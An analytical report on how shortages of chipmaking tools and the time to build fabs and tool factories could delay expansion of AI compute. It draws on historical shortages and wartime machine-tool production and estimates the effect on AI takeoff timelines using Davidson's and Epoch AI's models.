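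On the middle values, the fab building takes 24 months, and the tools take 33 if tool makers and their suppliers have to build new factories, so the tools are ready nine months after the building. If the existing factories are large enough, the tools take only 15 months and are ready before the building.

The extra delay depends most on how long the assembly plant and the fab building take. A company that can put up a fab in 15 months would lose 18 months to new tool factories, while one that needs three years would lose nothing. A tool shortage would therefore delay an experienced builder in Taiwan more than a newcomer in the United States, whose project would be slow anyway. The ramp affects the total time more than any other step, but it doesn't change the extra delay because it takes just as long with or without new tool factories. Combining the least favourable values gives an extra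 delay of 32 months.

Planning and permits could push the delay beyond this range. Omroep Brabant's *Bouw nieuwe ASML-campus feestelijk van start* reports that ASML began planning its Eindhoven campus three years before breaking ground, so the first phase will take about six years from plan to completion. If a tool maker started planning only when the surge began and also took about six years, the extra delay would be nearly five years.

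IO+'s *ASML breaks ground on a 20,000-worker Eindhoven campus* (2026) describes some of the obstacles ASML faced. The company needed a permit for nitrogen emissions, which the province granted only in March 2026, and the campus also needs a larger high-voltage station nearby. Three of the nine landowners refused the city's offer and faced expropriation. Opponents took four objections to the Dutch Council of State. A tool maker in a hurry could choose an easier location, and CNA's *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion* says ASML threatened in 2024 to take new manufacturing abroad. But a company that did this would have to train a new workforce far from its engineers and suppliers.

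The opening date is also uncertain. IO+ expects the first staff in early 2028, while ASML (2026) says only that it will complete the first phase in 2029. ASML also says the first 3,000 or more workplaces are mainly for teams moving from its existing sites. The move could free space for more cabins there, but ASML would still need extra technicians to use them.

The other risk is a single part with a very long wait. ETNews reports that some Japanese suppliers of critical parts for laser systems now quote delivery times of 40 months. According to CNews, customers have offered to pay more for faster delivery, but the suppliers have no free capacity. If a tool that every fab needed depended on such a part, and the tool maker had none in stock, the extra delay would be 25 months using the middle values. The 40-month figure has passed through several news outlets and refers to a few unnamed companies,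 so it is better evidence that such waits exist than that they will hold up the whole industry.

### Why the delay works like a queue

The formula gives the wait for tools that depend on a new factory. Existing factories keep shipping in the meantime, so only some customers have to wait. In an invented example, a tool maker can build 60 scanners a year, and customers suddenly start ordering 120. The company immediately starts building a new factory, which opens three years later and raises its output to 150 a year.

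| End of year | Scanners ordered | Scanners delivered | Scanners still owed | Wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 1 year |
| 2 | 240 | 120 | 120 | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 360 | 180 | 180 | 1.2 years |
| 4 | 480 | 330 | 150 | 1 year |
| 6 | 720 | 630 | 90 | 0.6 years |
| 9 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 0 | none |

The new factory takes three years to build, and by the time it opens, customers already have half of the scanners they ordered. Modeling every tool as three years late would leave out these deliveries. The longest wait is eighteen months, for customers who order eighteen months into the surge.

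The shortage continues after the factory opens because the tool maker can build only 30 more scanners a year than customers order. Clearing the backlog therefore takes another six years. If the new factory raised output to 180 scanners a year instead of 150, it would take three. The size of the new factory can matter as much as its opening date.

The effect on AI also depends on whose orders the tool maker fills first. If AI chip makers placed half of the orders and were served first, they would get all their scanners on time, and makers of phone and car chips would bear the whole delay.

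A queue does the least harm for tools that a fab buys in large numbers, since a fab with half its scanners can run at roughly half its planned output. But a fab also needs at least one working machine of every essential kind, and if any kind is missing, the rest of its tools sit idle. In *Tooling up the CHIPS Act*, a Deloitte article on equipping fabs, Hamling says that a new fab needs hundreds of tools, which make up about half of its cost, and that most take several weeks to install.

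### The tool shortage of 2021 and 2022

Chip sales boomed during the pandemic, and chipmakers ordered more tools than the industry could build. Evertiq's *Material shortages impede semiconductor equipment lead time* reports TrendForce's estimates that the usual wait for a tool, excluding EUV scanners, rose from 3–6 months to 12–18 months, and then to 18–30 months in 2022. Older lithography machines were the scarcest, followed by deposition and etch tools.

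Other reports give somewhat shorter waits. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, reported that waits rose from six months in mid-2021 to more than 18. Windows Central's *New report casts doubt over chip industry's ability to keep up* cites figures from the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei of three to four months in 2019, 10 to 12 in 2021 and up to 18 in 2022.

Parts shortages caused much of the trouble. According to Taiwan News, tool makers were short of lenses, valves, pumps, engineering plastics and electronic modules, and TSMC, Samsung and the Taiwanese foundry UMC sent executives abroad to press for deliveries. The tool makers were also short of chips. The Elec's *Shortage of chip needed for equipment production exasperating situation, sources say* reported waits of 14 months for one kind of KLA measuring tool, 13 months for tools from Applied Materials and about 12 months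 for tools from Tokyo Electron. These reports fit the part of the formula in which one supplier can hold up a tool maker that has enough factory capacity.

The shortage also made customers wait for machines. TechSpot reports that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said the company could meet at best about 60% of demand for advanced lithography machines, so most of the machines customers wanted were still arriving. According to Fortune (2022), Wennink told reporters that some customers were skipping the usual quality tests on new tools to use them sooner, which he had never seen before.

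Although the wait for tools grew by a year or two, TrendForce expected it to delay fab expansions by only two to nine months. The delay is shorter because much of the wait overlaps with construction. Suppose a company orders its tools on the day it starts a fab building that takes 21 months. Tools that take 18 months arrive before the building is ready, while tools that take 30 months delay the fab by nine months. This range of zero to nine months is close to TrendForce's, but TrendForce also counted construction delays, so part of the match may be coincidence.

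The loss of chip output was smaller still. TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in the world's foundry capacity in 2023 from 10% to 8%. Capacity at the end of the year would be less than 2% below the earlier forecast, a loss of about two and a half months of growth. The forecast covered all foundries, many of which make older kinds of chip, so the effect on the most advanced fabs could have been larger.

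Output caught up with demand within a few years, but partly because demand fell. In early 2022, the TechInsights analyst Lati expected parts shortages to ease in the coming quarters (*Customers Are Clamoring for More Capacity*), but this was too optimistic. By mid-2022, sales of phones, PCs and televisions were weakening. ASML sold a third more EUV scanners in 2023 than in 2022, then fewer in 2024. *6個月變1年！半導體擴產遇瓶頸*, a July 2026 Taiwanese news report by 陳, puts the normal wait before the current shortage at about six months, so the old backlog had cleared before this shortage began.

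The episode is therefore good evidence of how a moderate tool shortage affects fabs, but not of how a sustained surge in orders would. Foundry capacity was growing by 10–13% a year, far below the doubling in the scanner example, and tool makers never had to keep up with several years of rapidly rising orders.

### The shortage of 2026

The new shortage is more relevant to takeoff because AI is driving it and customers expect it to last. By July 2026, some waits for the main tools from the five largest makers had doubled from six months to a year. TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026) reports waits of 12 months for etch and deposition tools, more than 18 for advanced packaging and testing equipment, and up to 24 for imported radio-frequency power supplies, which drive the plasma in many tools. The Chinese tool makers AMEC and Piotech can deliver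 in nine to ten months, so Chinese fabs have some alternatives, though not for EUV scanners.

Most waits for tools are still shorter than the time it takes to build a fab. The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026) reports that tools typically take 18 months to two years to arrive. Samsung plans to break ground on its first fab in Yongin, South Korea, in October 2026 and start operations in 2029, so it has time to order most of its tools. SK Hynix wants to start production at its Yongin fab in October 2027, so it must already have ordered anything with a wait of more than a year. An industry official told the newspaper that it was difficult to call this a bottleneck yet, but that it could become one if strong demand lasted beyond 2030.

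Tool makers have also raised their sales quickly without waiting for new factories. The industry association SEMI (2026) reports that tool sales reached $48.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% higher than a year earlier and 21% higher than in the previous quarter. Some of the increase may come from higher prices and more expensive models, but the industry clearly had a lot of room to grow. SEMI had expected sales to rise by only 23% for all of 2026, and its July forecast for 2028 implies growth of about 18% a year after that. If tool makers can keep beating these forecasts with their existing plants, fewer fabs will have to wait for a new tool factory.

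### Can tool makers expand before the orders arrive?

The calculations above assume that no one starts building until the surge begins. A tool maker that sees the surge coming can start earlier, which removes part or all of the extra delay. In the five-year example, the total falls back to three years if the tool maker starts its assembly plant one year before the surge and the parts supplier starts two years before. The parts supplier has to start first, even though it is furthest from the AI companies in the supply chain and usually learns about their plans last.

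ASML is already doing some of this. On the July 2026 earnings call, Dassen said of orders for 2028, "we're not waiting, we're preempting" (Benzinga transcript). Better information makes this easier. *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026), from the investment newsletter Money Morning, reports that Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, said in October that the company now plans three to five years ahead with its manufacturing partners, instead of one or two. TrendForce reports that Samsung and SK Hynix are considering ordering their tools earlier.

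Past experience makes tool makers cautious. According to SemiAnalysis, they were very optimistic in 2018, just before chipmakers cut their spending. Orders slowed, and shares in Applied Materials and Lam Research fell by more than 40%. A company that had just opened a large factory would have had to pay for it out of shrinking sales. ETNews reports that suppliers now worry the industry will have too much capacity by the time a new line is ready, in 12 to 18 months, and that Japanese parts makers are the most reluctant to expand.

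Toolmakers can also benefit from shortages. Nick Rossolillo of Chip Stock Investor, which owns ASML shares, says in NDTV Profit's *ASML Bottleneck* that staying short of capacity "protects the business" and cushions it in weaker years. He thinks orders could soften in 2028 or 2029, after customers finish several new plants. ASML has also agreed on higher prices with its main customers. Tom's Hardware reports that these will start to affect its results in 2027 and have their full effect from 2028. The extra income could pay for new factories, but the higher prices also let ASML earn more without building as many.

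ASML has a strong reason not to let the shortage go on too long, since it could lose sales and the goodwill of customers who have no other supplier. Smaller suppliers have a weaker incentive to expand. A maker of valves or laser parts gets only a small share of the value of a finished tool, but it would bear the full cost of an empty plant. Guaranteed orders or advance payments would help, and the chipmakers and AI companies that lose most from a delay could afford them. Without them, parts suppliers are more likely than ASML to cause the long delays in the formula.

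### Would a shortage of power hide the delay?

AI chips need data centres with enough electricity, and some analysts think supplying that power is now harder than making the chips. If power arrived later than chips, a delay in tools would have less effect. On the middle values, new fabs reach full output after 48 months, or 57 if tool makers have to build new factories. Those nine extra months would cause no delay if the power for the chips took 60 months, a five-month delay if it took 52, and the full nine-month delay if it took 36.

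There is good evidence that power is scarce. DIGITIMES's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (June 2026) says that companies are turning to on-site generation because they can't get grid connections in time. Most use gas turbines, but fuel cells are becoming an alternative. *Power, not GPUs, is the limiting factor for AI data centers* (2026), by the consulting firm Roland Berger, also identifies grid connections as a bottleneck. It adds that operators have to deliver far more electricity to each rack inside the data centre and remove the heat.

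Chips are scarce too. Su said in October that AMD needed more capacity for advanced wafers and could use more supply even after a large increase planned for 2027. Fouquet said the same month that leading chipmakers expect demand for their products to exceed supply through at least 2028. AMD and ASML benefit if investors believe these claims, but high rents for old AI chips and memory makers' large profits support them. If power were the only limit, unused chips would pile up and their prices would fall.

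The building times also suggest that power won't remain a tighter limit than chip production for long, so the delay from new tool factories would soon matter. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant two to three. A major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for tools to arrive, and a new cutting-edge fab takes four to five. Epoch AI doesn't list new tool factories separately, and building them would add to the time needed to expand chip production. However, some large American power plants have taken as long as six years to build, so a company that depended on one could still get its chips before its electricity.

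Power may well have been the tighter limit in mid-2026, but the fabs that would need new tool factories would not reach full output until about 2031. That gives power companies and data centre builders more than four years to add supply. If they keep moving to on-site generation, any current power shortage could be over by the time the tool delay would matter.

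## Could AI labour or emergency spending shorten the wait?

If AI did all office work ten times as fast as people do, the time needed to build a fab and bring it to full output would probably fall by less than a quarter. Larger savings would require faster physical work, which robots might eventually provide. An emergency programme could provide some of that speed-up sooner. A new fab takes about 57 months to reach full output if tool makers also have to build factories. If every step matched the quickest cases, the total would fall to between 33 and 39 months.

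### What a faster step saves

When steps have to follow one another, the total time is the sum of each step's time (t) divided by its speed-up (s):

total time = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃ + …

Suppose a project takes four years, with one year of design and planning and three years of physical work.

| What gets faster | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 3 | 4 years |
| Design and planning, ten times | 1/10 + 3 | 3.1 years |
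| Design and planning, without limit | 0 + 3 | 3 years |
| Physical work, twice | 1 + 3/2 | 2.5 years |
| Design and planning ten times, physical work twice | 1/10 + 3/2 | 1.6 years |

Doubling the speed of physical work saves a year and a half, while even instant design saves only a year. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part takes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies the law to chip development and adds a term for the work that automation creates, such as checking AI output. If those checks took ten weeks, the 3.1 years in the table would become 3.3.

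Many steps in a fab project overlap, so speeding one up can save less time than the rule suggests. In the 57-month case, the tool maker needs 24 months to build its assembly plant. Halving that time saves only three months, because the plant is then ready before the parts arrive. Halving the 24-month ramp saves 12 months, because no other step overlaps with it. AI that helped engineers find defects faster during the ramp could therefore save more time than AI that helped tool makers plan their factories.

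### Why a Samsung engineer expects little from AI

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States has estimated how much chip manufacturing would speed up if an AI system did all digital office work at ten times human speed. SEMI projects that the world's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below will grow by 14% a year. The engineer thinks such a system would raise this growth rate by 20–30% over the next two to three years, to between 16.8% and 18.2%. After three years, capacity would be 8–11% larger than without the AI.

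His main argument is that office work isn't what holds fabs back:

- Tool makers can't expand quickly. ASML makes about 65 EUV scanners a year, and its suppliers need time to make more of their precise parts. (He also gives the figure as 65 a quarter, which must be a slip.)
- Engineers raise yield by running wafers through the process, studying the failures and trying again. This has usually taken one to two years for a leading-edge process.
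- Some steps take a fixed time. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and technicians have to run new equipment for weeks or months to expose faults that appear only with use.

AI can analyse the results of a trial faster, but each trial wafer still takes months to go through the fab. Simulation probably cannot replace these trials, because a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and no existing model captures all such interactions. Some failures appear only when a fab processes a thousand wafers a day. Sensors may also miss the signal that an AI would need to find the cause of a failure.

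He expects almost no further gain from humanoid robots. Purpose-built machines already move and process the wafers in an advanced fab, so humanoid robots could only take over maintenance and repairs. He thinks this might raise output by less than 1%. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin a great deal of production, so fabs would test robots for months before relying on them. Technicians are in short supply, but companies can train more of them fairly quickly. Entry-level courses take 8 to 10 weeks, and a full qualification takes two years.

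He would change his mind if ASML's output jumped from about 65 scanners a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML plans to make 110 or more in 2028, which would be a rise of about 70% in two years, far short of tripling. He would also reconsider if AI could predict yield without test wafers, if concrete could reach full strength in hours, if there were a way of printing chips without EUV that companies could quickly build machines for, or if another complex industry had used automation to do away with physical trials.

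He calls the 20–30% a guess based on his experience. Amdahl's law offers a rough check. If design and planning originally took 19–26% of a project's time and AI made them ten times faster, the project would finish 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. That share is believable, so his estimate is reasonable for AI that can't do physical work, assuming capacity growth speeds up in proportion.

But his baseline may be too low. Under ASML's plans, orders alone will make the number of EUV scanners in use grow 30–40% faster than it did in 2025, a larger speedup than he expects from AI labour. Scanner numbers are only a rough guide to wafer capacity, but the money an AI boom brings into the industry could matter more than AI's engineering work.

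### What faster computing has achieved so far

The figures Wang collected show much larger gains in calculation than in manufacturing. Before a fab makes a mask, software calculates how to distort the pattern so that the light prints the intended shape. Nvidia, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys announced in 2024 that they had made some of these calculations 40 to 60 times faster. By contrast, a McKinsey analysis from August 2026 linked AI to a rise of about 3–5% in fab equipment throughput in selected uses.

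Neither figure measures a whole fab, and Wang took both from other sources. The first comes from companies that sell or use the software. It also describes a new computing platform, so it is weak evidence about AI labour.

If mask calculations take two weeks of an eight-month path from finished design to finished chip, making them 50 times faster shortens the path by only about 6%. Raising equipment throughput by a few percent could help more because, like ASML's upgrades, it would apply to machines already in use.

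Wang also works through scenarios for a chip project that runs from specification to a tested device. In the middle scenario, design is four times as fast, design checking is twice as fast and fabrication is 3% faster, and the project takes 32% less time. In the most optimistic one, design is eight times as fast and fabrication is 10% faster, and the project takes half the time. Wang, an independent researcher who drafted the paper with AI help, invented these inputs to illustrate the arithmetic, not as forecasts.

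The paper's most useful point is that AI can save manufacturing time by preventing mistakes. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that an advanced chip spends about 14 to 20 weeks in the fab. A serious error can mean repeating the whole process, so an AI that caught it beforehand would save those weeks even if the fab's machines ran no faster.

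### The case for a much larger speed-up

The same reasoning applies to the ramp. If each full trial of a process takes three months, eight consecutive rounds take two years. An AI that chose its experiments better might need only four rounds, which would save a year. This is more than the nine months that new tool factories add in the middle case.

Engineers can also run many experiments at once by giving different wafers different settings. Testing twelve settings one after another would take three years, while testing them together takes three months. At the start of a ramp, most chips fail anyway, so the fab loses little by using wafers for experiments. But the best second experiment often depends on the results of the first, and, as the Samsung engineer pointed out, some failures appear only at high volume. Testing in parallel can therefore reduce the number of rounds, but probably not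 to one.

Physical processes that take a fixed time are a smaller obstacle than his examples suggest. If concrete takes a month to harden, running in the equipment takes two months and four rounds of test wafers take a year, they add up to 15 months, about a quarter of the 57. The rest is mostly labour, coordination and waiting for parts, permits or people. Exyte estimates that a fab takes twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan. Concrete hardens no faster in Taiwan, so the difference is good evidence that much of the remaining time can be cut.

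Robots could help more with construction than with running a finished fab. Robots that were skilled enough could install tools, the work that delayed TSMC's first Arizona fab. They could also assemble scanners and make mirrors. They could work day and night, and a company could copy one robot's training to all the others. Until such robots exist, AI could guide less experienced people through the work step by step.

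AI engineers could also redesign tools to make them easier to produce. They might replace a part that needs hand adjustment with one that software corrects, or split a machine into modules that more suppliers can make. This could be valuable for etchers and pumps, but it is riskier for scanners because chipmakers would have to use more test wafers to prove that the new version prints as accurately as the old one.

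Davidson and Rose Hadshar extend the argument about robots in an essay for Forethought, a research organisation. They describe an "industrial explosion" in which AI first directs human workers and robots later build factories that make more robots. They think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years and that robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year. A stock of robots that doubled every year would grow sixteenfold in four years, roughly the time it takes to build one fab and bring it to full output.

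Robots need motors, bearings and fairly ordinary chips, so robot makers could expand without waiting for EUV scanners. But more robots would not relieve a shortage of EUV mirrors until they could make the mirrors or build the machines that do. Nor could robots shorten a fab project already under way until there were many of them. The engineer's 20–30% figure is therefore a better guide to the first few years after AI masters office work, while Forethought's argument is more relevant to later rounds of construction.

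### How the United States got its machine tools

The American arms industry faced a similar shortage in the Second World War, when it lacked enough machine tools, the powered machines such as lathes and grinders that cut metal into precise parts. A new aircraft or tank plant could make nothing without them, and machine tool builders needed them too. According to TIME, the machine tool industry was the first that people in Washington called a bottleneck when they began to discuss national defence.

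| Year | Machine tools made in the United States ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1938 | 145 |
| 1939 | 200 |
| 1940 | 400–450 |
| 1941 | 750–840 |
| 1942 | about 1,200 |

The 1938 figure comes from *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013), a reprint of an account from the time. The next three rows combine figures from the Office for Emergency Management's bulletin *Defense* and two wartime TIME articles, *Tooling up for 44-54?* and *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2016) gives average shipments of $100 million a month between April 1942 and June 1943, which the last row shows as an annual rate.

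Output rose sixfold in three years, or about 80% a year, though higher prices account for part of the increase. In early 1942, the War Production Board asked for $166 million worth a month, but shipments over the following period averaged only about 60% of that. The trade magazine American Machinist puts peak production in 1942.

The industry grew partly by hiring. TIME reports that employment rose from 43,000 to 110,000 between 1939 and 1941, while deliveries rose from $200 million to $840 million. Deliveries per worker rose by about 64%, again before adjusting for higher prices. In April 1941, President Roosevelt urged the industry to work 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, recalled in a wartime memoir quoted by Rosenblatt that the bottleneck "always remained narrow" because skilled craftsmen were scarce and lived in only a few parts of the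 country.

Help from other industries made a large difference. *1941 mechanical engineering* describes how the government encouraged outside firms to build well-known machine tool designs. One General Motors plant made planers, which cut flat surfaces, using an established builder's drawings and patterns. Companies that had made printing presses or hoists produced other machine tools. TIME's *Bottlenecks* reports that firms with spare machine tools, such as the car-parts maker Borg Warner, used them to make parts for aircraft companies and other arms makers.

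Even so, weapons arrived long after the machine tools to make them were ordered. TIME reported in 1942 that most weapons then in use were about six months old and came from plants that had opened in 1941 with machine tools ordered in late 1940. The magazine expected tools made in 1942 to produce weapons that would reach the fighting in late 1943 or 1944.

Planners expected the US mobilisation for the Second World War to take 18 months, but it took several years, according to *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. Poor organisation caused some of the delay. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman 1996) recounts that the government set up its first mobilisation agency in August 1939 but did not set up its final supervisory agency until May 1943. Arms production peaked in late 1943 and early 1944. Gropman argues that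 better management could have produced more weapons sooner.

The rapid growth in shipments increased the number of machine tools in use surprisingly little. Ristuccia and Tooze estimate that the number in American metalworking plants rose from 896,000 at the start of 1940 to 1,518,000 at the end of 1944, which is 69% in five years, or 11% a year. ASML already plans to expand the world's stock of EUV scanners faster than that, from about 300 in use at the end of 2025 to 560 at the end of 2028, a rise of 87% in three years.

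The wartime surge also did not end shortages for good. Machine tools were short again by 1952, when the U.S. Congress's *Machine-Tool Shortages* found that even some of the largest makers of jet engines couldn't get enough. In 1942, TIME had written that machine-tool builders might have little to do until 1954 if customers put all the new tools to civilian use after the war.

### What aircraft plants achieved under pressure

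Aircraft production grew much faster than the stock of machine tools. The United States made fewer than 6,000 planes in 1939 and more than 96,000 in 1944, according to American Machinist. Planes also got larger, so annual output by weight rose 64-fold, or about 2.3-fold per year. The federal government paid for most of the new plants and owned about 90% of the industry's capacity by the end of the war. Contractors built some factories in as little as 30 days.

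Learning to use the factories took much longer. Nearly every model needed more than a year to go from the fifth plane to the five-hundredth. Ford knew more about mass production than almost any other company, but its huge Willow Run bomber plant produced very little in its first two years. Fabs have a similar problem when they ramp up production. New designs usually took two to three years to reach the fifth plane, so nearly all the models that the United States made in large numbers were already in development by June 1940.

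Once production was under way, efficiency rose quickly. Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labour to assemble a B-17 bomber in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944. Aircraft makers divided the work into simple steps that new workers could learn, moved the planes along production lines and redesigned parts to make them easier to build.

The economist Ethan Ilzetzki studied wartime records and found that rising orders increased productivity most in the aircraft plants that were most short of capacity. These plants improved their methods, outsourced more work and reduced absenteeism. This is better evidence of how pressure affects productivity than the B-17 figures, since Boeing's efficiency would have risen with experience anyway.

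Metalworking plants also got much more from their machines. Ristuccia and Tooze estimate that output per machine tool rose by 131% between 1939 and 1944. This contributed more to output growth than the 69% rise in the number of machine tools.

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. Workers at separate modification centres did between a quarter and a half of the labour on military planes, often very inefficiently, so hours at the main factory leave out much of the work. The American economy was also still recovering from the Depression. Metalworking output in 1939 was 17% below its 1929 level, which left a lot of room to use existing machines and workers more fully. Productivity across all manufacturing was lower at the end of the war than in 1941.

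### How far the comparison carries to EUV

Emergency spending would probably speed up EUV production much less than it sped up machine tool production. The American machine tool industry consisted of about 800 small family firms, and many other companies had the skills and equipment to build a lathe or planer of proven design. Only ASML can build an EUV scanner, and although other manufacturers could make more of the frames, vacuum chambers and wiring, they couldn't start producing Zeiss mirrors from a set of drawings.

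Chipmaking also has less unused capacity than the United States had when it entered the Second World War. Five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941. Chipmakers already try to run their scanners day and night, so they can't gain much from extra shifts. ASML's planned models would raise the rated speed of a new scanner by 43% in five years, about a third of the wartime rise in output per machine tool.

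Hacker doubts that the United States could repeat the wartime effort even for weapons, because modern ones depend on complex global supply chains and the country has lost much of the spare civilian industry it could once convert. Both problems are worse for EUV. The US government could direct American factories in 1942, but today it would need the cooperation of governments and companies in the Netherlands, Germany and elsewhere.

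The comparison works better for the rest of the fab. Contractors could finish buildings much sooner if governments sped up permits and paid for extra shifts. Several companies make etch and deposition tools, and other precision-engineering firms could learn to make many of the parts for these tools. Governments could also pay for plants that private suppliers consider too risky to build, as the United States did for aircraft. This would matter most for small companies that supply parts.

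The industry time ranges used in the earlier delay calculation give a rough limit on what such a programme could achieve. If it cut every step to the shortest time in its range, the fab building would take 15 months, and the tools would be ready after 21 months, even though tool makers and their suppliers would have to build new plants. With a 12-month ramp, the total would be 33 months instead of 57. If building a scanner still took nine months instead of three, the total would be 39 months.

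New tool factories would still account for 6 to 12 months of those totals, compared with nine months in the middle case. The programme would speed up both the fab building and the tool factories, so the building would still have to wait for its tools.

Starting the tool factories early would remove this delay more reliably than speeding up construction, and in the middle case a nine-month head start would be enough. Britain and France had given American aircraft makers a similar head start by 1940, investing $72 million in their factories. By one estimate, this brought the wartime expansion forward by about a year.

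## What would a longer hardware delay do to AI takeoff?

A longer hardware delay would probably lengthen takeoff by much less than the delay. On a rough calculation using numbers from Davidson's model, each extra year of delay makes a three-year takeoff about three months longer. The effect would be close to zero if better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, and much larger if software research can't speed up without more chips.

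### What the Full Takeoff Model implies

Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. The summary from Open Philanthropy shows how the estimated length of takeoff changes as he adds detail. Each row of the table includes the rows above it, and from the second row on he treats investment more carefully.

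| What the estimate includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment, at an average of half an order of magnitude a year | 8 years |
| More bottlenecks on that investment | 12 years |
| AI that speeds up research and economic growth | 5 years |
| Uncertainty about the inputs | 4 years |
| The chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

The speed in the first row is an average. At first, the effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year, because developers give that run a rising share of the world's AI chips. Once the share can't rise further, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year.

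Raising the share doesn't require a new factory, so the hardware delay doesn't slow this part of takeoff. Raising the share also explains many of the fastest takeoffs in Davidson's simulations, where takeoff lasts 0.8 years at the 10th percentile and 12.5 years at the 90th. Most takeoffs of less than a year either combine a short distance with plenty of room to raise the share, or start when AI already does much of the research. Opening a tool factory three years later doesn't affect these takeoffs.

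Epoch AI describes the parameter sensitivity analysis on the model's website as superficial. A simple calculation shows that a fixed delay doesn't change the length of takeoff if chips improve at a constant rate. Buyers are a year behind the newest designs both when takeoff starts and when it ends, so they get the same improvement in between. The delay matters only if hardware research speeds up during takeoff, because buyers then have to wait for the faster progress to reach them.

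Suppose that effective compute has to grow by 3.3 orders of magnitude, the median in Davidson's simulations, and that this takes three years with a one-year hardware delay. Suppose also that the doubling time of FLOP/$ in the laboratory falls from 2.5 years to nine months on the day takeoff starts, and that everything else adds to effective compute at a steady pace.

| Hardware delay | Length of takeoff |
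|---|---|
| None | 2.8 years |
| 1 year | 3.0 years |
| 2 years | 3.2 years |
| 3 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 years or more | 3.6 years |

With a delay of four years, takeoff ends before any of the faster hardware progress reaches buyers, so a longer delay can't slow it further. If new tool factories added nine months to the delay for the 40% of improvements that need a new fab, the average delay would rise by 0.3 years, and takeoff would last less than a month longer.

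This calculation understates the effect in two ways. Worse chips also reduce the AI labour available for research, which slows software and hardware progress. And a tool shortage reduces the number of chips as well as their quality.

The number of chips matters most near the end of takeoff. Davidson distinguishes between AI that can perform a task and AI that could automate it, which also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he estimates that a system with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $10 an hour to run, the rent for ten A100s. He adds that heavy demand could raise this price, and the supply of chips would then be the main limit on how many AIs the world could run. A long hardware delay could therefore leave the world with AI that can do every cognitive task but too few chips to replace the people who do them,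 in which case takeoff would not be over by Davidson's definition.

### Delay as a cost in GATE

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) represents the difficulty of expanding compute as a rising price. The faster the stock of compute grows, the more each new unit costs on average. Its cost formula can be rearranged as:

cost per unit / normal cost = ((1 + Tg)^χ − 1) / (χTg)

Here g is the compute added in a year as a share of the compute already installed, T is a timescale in years, and χ sets how steeply the cost rises. The defaults are T = 2 and χ = 4, compared with T = 1 and χ = 2 for ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. The table shows the cost per unit, as a multiple of the normal cost, when χ = 4.

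| Compute added in a year (g) | T = 1 | T = 2 (default) | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 100% | 3.8 | 10 | 39 |

The cost per unit depends on the timescale T and the growth rate g only through their product, so doubling either one raises it by the same amount.

The two-year value for T leaves out tool factories, even though *GATE* justifies its steep exponent partly by the time it takes to produce lithography machines, along with fabs and data centres. The value comes only from VerWey's fab construction times, which also exclude most of the ramp. A new fab needs four years to reach full output, and using that figure would put T at the top of the range *GATE* allows. Adding nine months for tool factories would raise T to 4.75 years. If compute grew by 25% a year, increasing T from 4 to 4.75 years would raise the cost per unit from 3.8 to 4.6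 times normal. If compute grew by 100% a year, the cost would rise from 39 to 57 times normal.

Costs this high don't fit recent experience. By Epoch AI's count, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a continuous growth rate of about 96%. At that rate, the formula's default settings imply that each unit cost about nine times as much as normal, but the highest rents for H100s were less than twice the cost of deploying them.

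One likely reason for the gap is that the formula applies the same multiplier to compute from a better chip design as to compute from a new fab, although a new design puts much less strain on the supply chain. The formula may become more realistic once companies have used up the gains from design and from reallocating wafers. (An example in the paper is also wrong. With T = 1 and χ = 2, a company that spends as much in a year as the whole stock is worth loses 27% of its money to these extra costs, not the "around 70%" in the paper's table.)

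The larger problem is that in *GATE*, enough money buys any amount of compute at once, while a real company has to wait for its fab however much it pays. Epoch AI has acknowledged that the model doesn't represent such waits very explicitly. It also doubts the model's result that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately.

### Delay when investors wait for results

Epoch AI made these criticisms in its 2025 essay on lead times, the time between planning an AI project and putting the result to use. It estimates that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in a company's compute. A company that needs less than $30 million worth of compute can rent it almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth of chips takes about half a year. A company that needs around $300 billion worth of compute needs new fabs, which take four to five years.

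In mid-2025, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to push this back to about 2035.

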